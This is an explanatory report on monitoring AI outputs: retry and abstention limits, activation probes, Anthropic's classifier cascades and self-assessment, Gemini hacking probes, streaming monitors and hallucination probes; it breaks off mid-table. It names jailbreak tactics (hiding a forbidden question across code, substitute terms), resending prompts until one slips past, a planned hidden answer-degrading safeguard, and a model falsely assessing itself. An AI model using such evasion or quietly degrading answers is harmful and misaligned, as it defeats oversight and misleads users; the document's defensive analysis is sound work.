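Each model wrote at least 200 programs for every problem in HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. Programs that passed HumanEval's own tests were accepted, and the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+ then identified which of those were wrong. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger set. The original tests rejected no correct programs, so the limit on how much resampling could help came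 entirely from wrong programs being accepted.

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The accepted programs that were wrong were also less readable than the correct ones. For example, they followed naming conventions less often.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each model one point for accepting a correct program, zero if no program passed, and a penalty for accepting a wrong one. They treated computing as free. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, because even a first attempt lost points on average.

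More attempts raised the error rate because models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and accepted programs for the remaining hard ones were more often wrong. The rate rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B. It rose slowly for the Code Llama models, so the Code Llama models could make many more attempts when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference. An operator therefore can't assume that one model's retry limit suits another.

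### Retrying or picking the best

With *best-of-N*, a service always generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the one with the least suspicious score, instead of retrying after an alarm. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proves that, for a given prompt, retrying is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts, as long as the accepted answers get steadily better as the threshold gets stricter.

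The monitor in the earlier examples can illustrate this. If the scores of good and bad answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detection rate of 70% with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90. With p = 0.1, picking the better of two answers gives a good one with probability

(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC = 0.81 + 0.162 = 0.972

so 2.8% of the answers are bad. A service that retries can use the same two attempts on average by setting a stricter threshold, one that accepts half of all attempts. Only 0.9% of its answers are then bad. It accepts a clearly good answer at once and saves its extra attempts for the doubtful ones. Best-of-N has a practical advantage, however, because a service can generate all the answers at the same time, while retries happen one after another.

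As the number of attempts grows, both methods approach the same limit. This limit depends on how well the monitor separates good answers from bad ones at the strictest thresholds, where it accepts only answers with almost perfect scores. If a bad answer is one ninth as likely as a good one to get such a score, even the strictest threshold can only divide the odds of a bad answer by nine. When 90% of answers are bad before filtering (p = 0.9), half the accepted answers are still bad.

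An operator can't find this limit by testing only a few attempts. Dorner and colleagues proved that two monitors can perform identically up to any chosen number of attempts, after which one stops improving and the other approaches perfect accuracy. They saw a milder version in an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the answers, and two larger models of the same family scored them. Dorner and colleagues capped retries at 25 and counted a problem as wrong if the scorer had accepted nothing by then. The two scorers gave the same accuracy when the average number of attempts was low, but clearly different accuracy as it rose.

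### When the same errors come back

These formulas assume that attempts at a prompt are independent, and that the monitor's chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is good or bad. Either assumption can fail. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some prompt every time, so p is 1. If the monitor misses 30% of wrong answers at random, the user gets a wrong answer 30% of the time with one attempt allowed, 51% with two and 66% with three. But if the model writes the same words every time, the activations are also the same, so a probe gives the same result each time. The user then gets a wrong answer on the first attempt for 30% of such prompts, and retrying only wastes computation for the other 70%.

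Retrying also helps less when the same prompt keeps triggering false alarms. If each attempt at a good prompt has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, only 0.1% of good prompts go unanswered after three attempts. If instead one good prompt in ten triggers an alarm every time, as the novelist's "Neo-Ebola" request might, 10% still go unanswered.

Repeated wrong answers are common enough to matter, and monitors are worse at catching them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent errors, which a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. As models grew larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but consistent ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. On science questions answered by an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe's AUROC was 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.79 for consistent ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy,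 which measures disagreement among samples, fell from 0.88 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

A second model can help because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, trained another probe on its activations and combined the two scores. In the Llama test, this raised the AUROC for consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Running the second model takes much more compute than an ordinary probe. That the models' errors overlap so little is also a reason to pass a repeatedly flagged question to another model.

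Even when the answers vary, a probe may be poor at telling the good ones from the bad. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model's answer to a factual question was right. They tested it on four collections, using 1,000 questions from each and ten answers per question. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC over all answers was 0.91 on one collection and 0.83 on another. Among answers to the same question, the AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for a second model, Ministral-3-8B.

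The probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer correctly. When Xi and colleagues used it to pick the best of several answers, it did about as well as taking the most common answer. When such a probe flags an answer, abstaining is a better response than resampling from the same model.

The effect on resampling can be large. Under the bell-curve assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.65 detects only 23% of bad answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On the p = 0.9 prompt, unlimited retries would then leave 88% of accepted answers bad, instead of the 75% expected from an AUROC of 0.90. To predict the effect of retries, an operator has to measure how well the monitor separates good from bad answers to the same prompt.

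Looped language models, which pass the text through the same layers several times, appear to give a somewhat stronger signal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same question and reports an AUROC of 0.74 on 73 such pairs, with a margin of error from 0.64 to 0.83. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs in which the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, but in only 52% of the others. The probe may therefore have been detecting early conclusions more than errors.

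Asking several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Replacing one randomly chosen verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. On the science questions of GPQA, the judges shared fewer errors, and using nine verdicts increased the share of questions with a correct accepted answer by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

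### Choosing how many attempts to allow

Because prompts differ so much, the average success rate is a poor guide to how many attempts a service needs. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

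Iyengar's alternative is a small labelled trial, typically with 8 to 64 answers per task. A program called SPLIT uses the trial to estimate how the model's and the checker's error rates vary from task to task. It then chooses how many attempts to make, which model or models to use, and how strict the checker should be. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming and software agents, using published answers from 26 models. On tasks outside the trial, the best version of SPLIT in each test came within 0.65 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as "always use the strongest model", fell at least 2.5 points short of that plan in at least one test. When SPLIT assumed that errors were independent, its losses were 1.2 to 4.8 times as large.

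In one test, a software agent tried to fix 492 real programming issues while a language model judged its patches. With one attempt per issue, the agent fixed 32.5% of the issues when every patch was accepted, and 25.1% when only patches that scored above 0.5 were accepted. The judge had rejected some correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT therefore used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

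This policy is meant to fix as many issues as possible, on the assumption that a wrong patch is no worse than no patch. An operator who wants to avoid harm may prefer the filter even for a single attempt. In the earlier example with p = 0.1, the monitor reduces good answers from 90% to 81%, but also bad ones from 10% to 3%.

A service should also repeat the trial when it changes models. On HumanEval, the basic tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the same tests miss a much larger share of them. Iyengar found that resetting the threshold for each model removed this effect for checkers that give a score.

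Another approach is to estimate the risk of each prompt before answering it. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, describes a method that repeatedly samples answers to a prompt, has an automatic checker label each one, and keeps a running estimate of the share that are bad. If the estimate is low enough, allowing for sampling error, the service returns the next answer the model generates. If it is too high, or still uncertain after a fixed number of samples, the service declines to answer.

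The method at least separates hard prompts from easy ones, which a simple retry loop doesn't. The experiment used Llama-3.3-70B, with at most 40 samples per question and a 95% confidence level. It allowed 40% of outputs to be bad, far more than most services would accept.

| Questions | Share answered | Average samples reported |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, with well-known answers | 100% | 9.3 |
| Medium, requiring some reasoning | 50% | 14.7 |
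| Hard, such as questions about future events | 0% | 6.1 |

The checker labeled none of the returned answers bad, but that result would not include any bad answers it missed. The sample counts are also inconsistent with the published formula. The formula needs at least 17 samples to approve a question at the 40% limit, even if every sample is good, and at least seven to reject one when every sample is bad. Both minimums are above the reported averages for easy and hard questions.

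A stricter limit would require far more samples. By the same formula, approving one prompt at a 1% limit would take about 32,000 samples without an error. Mohandas also assumes that the samples are independent and that the returned answer comes from the same distribution. The approach could make sense for a question that many users ask, since one set of samples would cover all of them, but hardly for a prompt the service receives only once.

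Most services can estimate how hard a prompt is with less effort by counting its alarms. In the uneven service, one alarm raises the chance that the prompt is hard from 11% to 44%, and two raise it to 84%. A reasonable default would be to retry once and, after a second alarm, abstain or pass the request to another model. The right limit depends on how varied the prompts are and how harmful a miss is.

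If a service abstains after one attempt but accepts the same request again, a user who wants a bad answer can resend the p = 0.9 prompt until one gets through. If misses are independent, the chance of getting one is 27% on the first try, 61% within three tries and 96% within ten. The limit therefore has to cover repeated requests from the same user, including reworded ones if the service can recognise them.

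## Stopping harmful and sensitive outputs, and what it has cost

Any public chatbot attracts some users who keep rewording a blocked request until they get an answer. Anthropic designed its live classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to withstand such users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four successive designs by the compute they used, the share of traffic they refused and the number of serious vulnerabilities that attackers found.

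### From two classifiers to a probe

The first design used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the response as it streamed, without seeing the prompt. Attackers got past both. Some scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a long computer program and asked the model to reassemble it, so the prompt looked like ordinary code. Others had the model answer in substitute terms, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so the response on its own seemed to be about food.

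Such disguises also make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Since the loss varies so much, attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The second design used a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the response together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes. It needed 50% more compute than the original pair. The third was a cascade in which a small classifier, about a third of the size of the larger one, checked everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. In the fourth, a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the small classifier. The probe monitors every response and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

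The second classifier does not simply overrule the probe. For the exchanges it checks, the final score combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The classifier can cancel a strong alarm from the probe only when it is confident. For example, if the alarm threshold is zero and the probe gives the novelist's "Neo-Ebola" request a logit of 3, a classifier logit of −5 makes the final score 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, and the response continues. With a classifier logit of −2, the score is 0.75, and the service refuses.

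This kind of mixture let through fewer stored attacks than the probe or the classifier did alone. The probe's scores agreed with the classifier's less than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe added new information. Anthropic picked the best weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

### What each design cost and refused

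Compute in the table is relative to the first design, which is set at 100. A vulnerability counts as serious if a single attack drew answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Compute | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
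| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Almost all the compute saved in the last step came from removing the small classifier, which had used 21.4 of the third design's 27.8 units, or about 77%. The larger classifier used the other 6.4 units to check 10% of traffic. Checking 5.5% would take 3.5 units, which matches the fourth design's total compute, so the probe adds too little to show up in these figures.

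An earlier version of the classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the first design in the table had a similar overhead, the fourth adds about 0.8%.

The design that used the least compute refused 500 exchanges per million, against 360 for the cascade without a probe. Some of the difference may be false alarms, since in an earlier test Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did. But the designs protected different models, and the mix of requests may have changed.

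Anthropic compares the 0.050% refusal rate with the 0.38% of its earlier classifiers, which makes the probe look more important than it was. The first design in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the probe.

A refusal rate also does not separate right refusals from wrong ones, but it does set an upper limit on false alarms. Even if all 500 refusals per million were mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05%. This limit applies only to the average across all traffic. If biology questions made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, the service would refuse 5% of them. A student who asked 50 such questions would have a 92% chance of at least one refusal, assuming the errors were independent.

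The 0.050% figure comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the new system scored real traffic alongside the live service during December 2025. This is a good way to measure refusals before users experience them, but it cannot show how attackers would adapt once the system started blocking them.

### How well it held up against attackers

Anthropic paid people to attack the system, a practice called *red-teaming*. They spent about 1,736 hours on the fourth design and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. The first design had four, which took an average of 27 hours to find.

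The fourth design had the lowest rate in the table, with one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence for ranking the designs. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third design's rate, one or none would occur about 48% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although attackers build on what they have already tried. It is safer to conclude that the fourth design showed no sign of being weaker while using about an eighth of the compute.

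The bounty programme's results also depend on who took part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design either, but experts outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. Red-team scores and refusal rates would not reveal such a gap, so an operator also has to check that every route to the model passes through the monitor.

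### Google's probes for hacking requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings shaped the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The study's probes read only the prompt, so they can flag a request before the model writes anything, and the service has no text to withdraw. However, they can miss attacks that become recognisable only in the response, such as a question split into pieces and hidden across a computer program.

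Hacking is a difficult subject for a monitor because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A security student, for example, may ask exactly how intruders got into a company's servers. The researchers therefore tested the probes separately on ordinary coding prompts and on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

They also tested very long prompts, with an average of more than 900,000 tokens, most of them ordinary code. The simplest probe failed on these because it averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 20 harmful tokens each raise the logit by 8, the average over 900,000 tokens rises by less than 0.0002. A moving average avoids this problem because the harmful tokens briefly dominate it, but a long prompt gives it many more chances to produce a false positive.

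The probe that Google selected for further tests scores every ten-token window, using learned weights that favor informative tokens, and takes the highest score. The table compares it with the two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the prompt.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Plain average | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
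| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| Harmless security conversations | 19.7% | 11.5% | 8.2% | 75.4% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| Published jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% | 3.0% |
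| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% | 14.2% |

No monitor did best on every measure. The moving average missed the fewest attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The selected probe did better than Flash on published jailbreaks but much worse on the story attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

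To compare the methods, they combine the error rates into one weighted score. When setting the threshold, they give the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. Because attacks are rare, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, each miss counts about 100 times as much.

On this score the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model. According to the study's text, one of the other new probes beat all the language models, but its published error of 2.50% is also higher than Flash's and Pro's. But the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

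A cascade combines a probe with a language model. Google's version uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends only the prompts in between to the language model. Anthropic's cascade instead sends on everything that scores high. With Flash as the second stage, Google's cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. In another comparison, the researchers used the language model on 8% of prompts and again got a lower error than with either method alone. The margins of error are wide and most overlap, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

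Training a probe directly on long prompts, the obvious remedy for the failures on them, gave an error of 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's, but cost 22 times as much. The redesigned probes came close to that error after training only on short prompts.

Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates would be high for outright refusal. At 0.7%, the selected probe would stop 7,000 of every million ordinary coding prompts, which is 14 times the total refusal rate of Anthropic's cascade. The rates come from test collections with thresholds chosen for the study, not from Gemini's live service. Still, they suggest that a probe for hacking needs a second check or a milder action than refusal.

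### How much of the response a monitor needs

Monitors that read the response as it is generated have more evidence than a prompt check, but they can act only after some text has been generated. The Streaming Content Monitor of Li and colleagues is a separate language model that reads the prompt and each new token of the response. On average, it stops a harmful response after 18% of the text. About half of its stops come within the first 10%, and more than 80% come within the first 30%.

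Harmful responses in the test data averaged about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. That can be enough to give a user the first steps of some instructions. Li and colleagues measured how much of the response the monitor had read, not the delay after harmful content began. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly through these responses, so some of the 75 words would often be harmful.

Training on partial text was essential to avoid stopping too many harmless responses. The researchers tested an ordinary seven-billion-parameter classifier, trained on complete responses, by running it on unfinished text. It caught 98.4% of harmful responses but also stopped 36.8% of harmless ones. Their own monitor of the same size, trained on partial text, caught 97.2% and stopped 2.3%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version performed about as well, catching 98.0% and stopping 2.1%.

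The monitor stops a response only after it has flagged a set number of tokens as harmful. Raising that number from one to ten increases the share of alarms that are correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowers the detection rate from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low number for children's services and a higher one for customer support, where false alarms annoy people more.

Those shares of correct alarms depend on test data in which about 44% of responses were harmful. In a service where only one response in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 98% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2.1% of harmless ones would raise about 21 false alarms for each correct one. The labels probably also make the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had a language model pick out harmful sentences and then marked every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful, which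 is a crude substitute for human judgement.

*AERIC* uses activations instead of a separate model and tries to flag harm before it appears. It computes one score that forecasts harmful text and subtracts a second that measures signs that the reply is supportive or calming. The subtraction is meant to prevent false alarms when the model is giving good help in a distressing conversation. A third score measures how far the activations have moved in an unsafe direction, compared with a safe answer to the same prompt.

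Its developers tested it on two collections of harmful requests, with a threshold chosen to flag at most 10% of safe responses in a calibration set. The alarm came within 64 tokens on 47% to 74% of requests, depending on the model and the collection. The test collections contained only prompts, so these percentages are not detection rates. An alarm would count as a success even if the model was politely declining the request. Stopping at the alarm withheld an average of 24 to 42 tokens from the user.

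On labelled conversations with implicit harm, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.68 for the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. On harmful advice, AERIC had 0.86 and Qwen3Guard 0.82. The margins of error overlap in both cases. The comparison also included ShieldGemma and WildGuard, two guards designed for complete responses. It did not include Kelp, which *AERIC* mentions as another monitor that checks output as it streams.

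| Monitor | What it reads | When it acts | Published errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Text of the prompt and response | After 18% of a harmful response, on average | Catches 95–98%, wrongly flags 2–4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion parameters | Text of the prompt and response | Median of 7 tokens after the onset | Catches 84.7% at a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe responses |
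| AERIC | Activations from one layer | Within 64 tokens on 47–74% of harmful prompts | Threshold allows alarms on up to 10% of safe responses |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. The figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream are from the comparison with ToRA, where its actual false-alarm rate on a second collection was 8.6%. All three monitors have false-alarm rates far too high for a service that ends the conversation at every alarm. Anthropic's limit is 0.05%, one-fortieth of the lowest rate among the three.

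The differences in delay are much clearer. In the *AERIC* latency test mentioned earlier, the paper's own monitor added about 2% to the response time and Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B added about 79%. ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which were made to check complete responses, had to reprocess the growing text repeatedly and added 159% and 217% respectively.

### Anthropic's check after the response

More false alarms are acceptable if nothing happens to the user when a monitor fires. Anthropic applies this principle in *self-assessment*, which *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) introduced. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of the conversation. The assessment gives the type of any harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason.

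The conversation is still in the key-value cache, so the model only has to process the instruction and a few new tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the extra compute is less than 2% (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026).

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is also a language model, so the figures measure agreement between two models, and harm that neither detects does not count as a miss. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment improved with model size. Among four models tested at the same false-alarm rate, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96%.

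However, self-assessment would have reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54% if it had been used to block messages live. 凤凰网 attributes this to the feedback that blocking gives attackers, who can see which message triggered the alarm, change it and try again. When the check runs silently, attackers don't get that feedback, and every further attempt adds to the record.

Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and sends the accounts with many serious ones to its safety team. This makes a 1% false-alarm rate workable. An ordinary customer with 100 conversations would get one false flag on average, and if errors were independent, only about 0.3% of such customers would get five or more. A customer with 50 harmful conversations would get about 39 flags. Errors are not fully independent, because someone like a biology teacher may trigger the same false alarm every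 day. This is one reason a person reviews the account before anyone acts.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues note that since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 describes one case in which a single business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Another investigation found a group using Claude to automate investment scams based on fake relationships.

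The assessment begins only after the user has received the answer, so it cannot stop a harmful one. The live cascade is still necessary for weapons, where one complete answer could do great damage. Finding the account within a day may prevent most of the harm from fraud or abuse that takes thousands of conversations. Having a model assess itself is also risky, because a model that deceives users in its answer could give a false assessment of that answer.

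### Fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a live monitor that flagged a broad range of requests. The model has the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. Fable 5's main safeguard was *fallback* to a weaker model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, lists three categories of request that triggered special handling: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model.

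The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the service switched to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports this and adds that the same question received a normal answer a day later. The incident shows that the monitor could react to the subject of biology even when the request carried no risk, but a single question is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

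For a question like this, falling back to the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, does little harm because it can explain protein well. A false alarm does more harm when the user needs Fable 5's additional ability, for example to find a subtle flaw in a large program. Such requests are also the most likely to trigger an alarm about hacking.

Anthropic had planned a hidden version of this safeguard that would have made answers worse when requests appeared to involve developing advanced language models. Researchers objected strongly, partly because anyone measuring the model's ability could have recorded degraded answers without knowing it. Within two days, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

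The reversal had a drawback, because users who can see an alarm can learn to avoid it, and the monitor then has to cover more requests. Self-assessment is weak as a live block for the same reason. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company as saying that invisible safeguards can have narrower targets and "very few false positives".

Accounts differ on whether the classifier became more sensitive. Leodex expects more false alarms after the change, while Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists the classifier's threshold as unchanged. Both could be right if Anthropic kept the threshold at first and widened the classifier's targets later.

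Anthropic's choice to make interventions visible is better for legitimate users. A false alarm gives them a worse answer, which they can question or replace if they know about the intervention but may rely on if they don't. Secrecy makes more sense for self-assessment because the monitor doesn't change the answer.

### Blocked security work and billing

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, argues that restrictive models slow down defenders during an attack, while attackers use tools without such limits. Cisco sells security products, so it is not neutral, but the concern is consistent with Google's test results, in which Flash flagged 14% of harmless security questions and the selected probe flagged 7%. If errors were independent, a defender who asked 20 such questions in one incident would have a 77% chance of at least one false alarm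 from the probe.

One remedy is to give the monitor information about what the user is permitted to do. In self-assessment, an administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction saying that a customer is legitimately testing specific software. According to 凤凰网, Claude then allows work on that software but still flags attacks on other targets. A linear probe has no instruction to edit, so a service would have to apply such exceptions to its alarms separately, for example by raising the threshold for approved customers.

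Developers also need to know why a response stopped. Before June 11, a program using Fable 5 got no signal when the hidden safeguard acted. Since then, the interface has returned a reason that software can read. Tech Jack Solutions notes that developers can log the alarm, handle it or show it to the user. Without the reason, a program might mistake the stop for a network fault and resend the same request, which would trigger the alarm again.

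If a classifier stops a 2,000-token program at token 1,500, Anthropic still bills the customer for those 1,500 tokens. If another model then writes the whole program, the customer pays for 3,500 output tokens, though the two models may have different prices. Refusals are 0.05% of traffic, so this hardly affects the average bill, but it matters to a laboratory or security firm whose work repeatedly triggers the classifier.

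To measure these problems, an operator has to separate them by type of user, because an average over all traffic combines millions of people who never see an alarm with a small number who see one every day. It would also help not to charge for a stop that later proves to be a false alarm, because the operator would then lose some money from the errors its threshold causes.

### Personal data, secrets and memorised text

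The published tests of Anthropic's cascade cover weapons, and those of Google's probes cover hacking. Neither set of tests gives a detection rate for private addresses, passwords or passages that a model has memorised from its training data. Because these outputs differ from harmful instructions in ways that affect the whole design, the error rates from those tests don't apply to them.

A leaked password may be only ten tokens long. The moving average described earlier could take seven tokens to react, and by then the user would have most of the password unless the service held text back. A rule that waits for ten suspicious tokens, like the most lenient setting of the Streaming Content Monitor, would stop the response only at the password's last token. To protect secrets, a service therefore needs a threshold on single tokens or short windows, and a buffer longer than the secret.

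Many secrets also have a fixed form, such as a card number or an access key, so pattern-matching software can recognise them without a probe. The service can then mask the secret and let the rest of the answer continue, if it has not already sent the secret. A probe could help most when the form of the text doesn't show that it is sensitive. For example, a private person's address looks like a shop's, and a memorised paragraph looks like any other prose.

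Testing a probe for these cases would require examples in which the same kind of text is sometimes private and sometimes public. Google removed personal information from the user traffic in its test data, so that data can't be used to measure leaks. A developer would instead need to plant invented names and passwords and count how many tokens of each reach the user.

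## Stopping wrong answers and failing reasoning

An invented date can be only a few tokens long, so a monitor has little time to catch it. Pattern matching can't detect it, because a false date has the same form as a true one. Obeso and colleagues therefore used web search to label individual names, dates and citations, and trained their probes on those labels.

### Labels from web search

They asked five open models for long answers with many specific details on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, figures and citations, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, unsupported or unverifiable. Anything not marked as supported counted as invented, so some true but obscure details are probably labeled false in the training data.

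A person checked 50 of Claude's labels by hand and agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of the errors, but it also marked 16% of the unaltered details as false. If it labelled real answers with the same error rates, and one detail in five was invented, it would mark 161 invented details and 126 true ones as false out of every 1,000 details. Even a perfect probe tested against these labels would appear to make many mistakes.

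### One high score per false detail

A label covers a whole phrase, such as "in 1896", but the error may be in a single token. Suppose a probe scores "in" at 0.05, "18" at 0.2 and "96" at 0.85. The ordinary loss averages −ln s over the three tokens, where s is a token's score, and comes to 1.59, although the probe scored the wrong token, "96", high. Obeso and colleagues add a *span-max* loss that uses only the highest score in the phrase, which here gives −ln 0.85, or 0.16. If the phrase is true, the span-max loss is −ln(1 − highest score), so every token has to score low to keep the loss small, and the same three scores would give 1.90.

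The full loss combines the two:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span-max loss

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, the probe gets feedback on every token. Later it can concentrate on the most informative token in each phrase.

The table shows detection rates for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The "adapted" probe includes small trained additions to the model's layers. Semantic entropy needs far more computation than either probe.

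| | Linear probe | Adapted probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details in long factual answers | 65% | 72% | 39% |
| Details in long medical answers | 65% | 71% | 26% |
| Short trivia answers | 86% | 95% | 55% |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 69% | 65% | 40% |

With the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapted probe caught 68% of the invented details in long factual answers, so about 70% is typical of the best probes. The result on mathematics is surprising because the probes were trained only on factual text. They may have learned a more general sign that the model is wrong.

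Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained made-up information worked fairly well on trivia, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89. On long answers, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, not much better than guessing.

The trained additions can make the model's writing worse if they also affect the text. In the smaller Llama model, unrestrained additions lowered a general knowledge score from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judge preferred the altered model's answers only 36% of the time. Penalising changes to the next-token probabilities prevented this damage and lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890.

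Probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, so developers still need the expensive labels for long answers. They can reuse labels from another model, however. A probe for a Mistral model did about as well when trained on labelled Llama answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

### Abstaining on factual questions

Obeso and colleagues tested the probes as a live safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that these models usually get wrong. The system abstained as soon as any token scored above the threshold. The next table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

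| Model | Questions answered | Answers that were right | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
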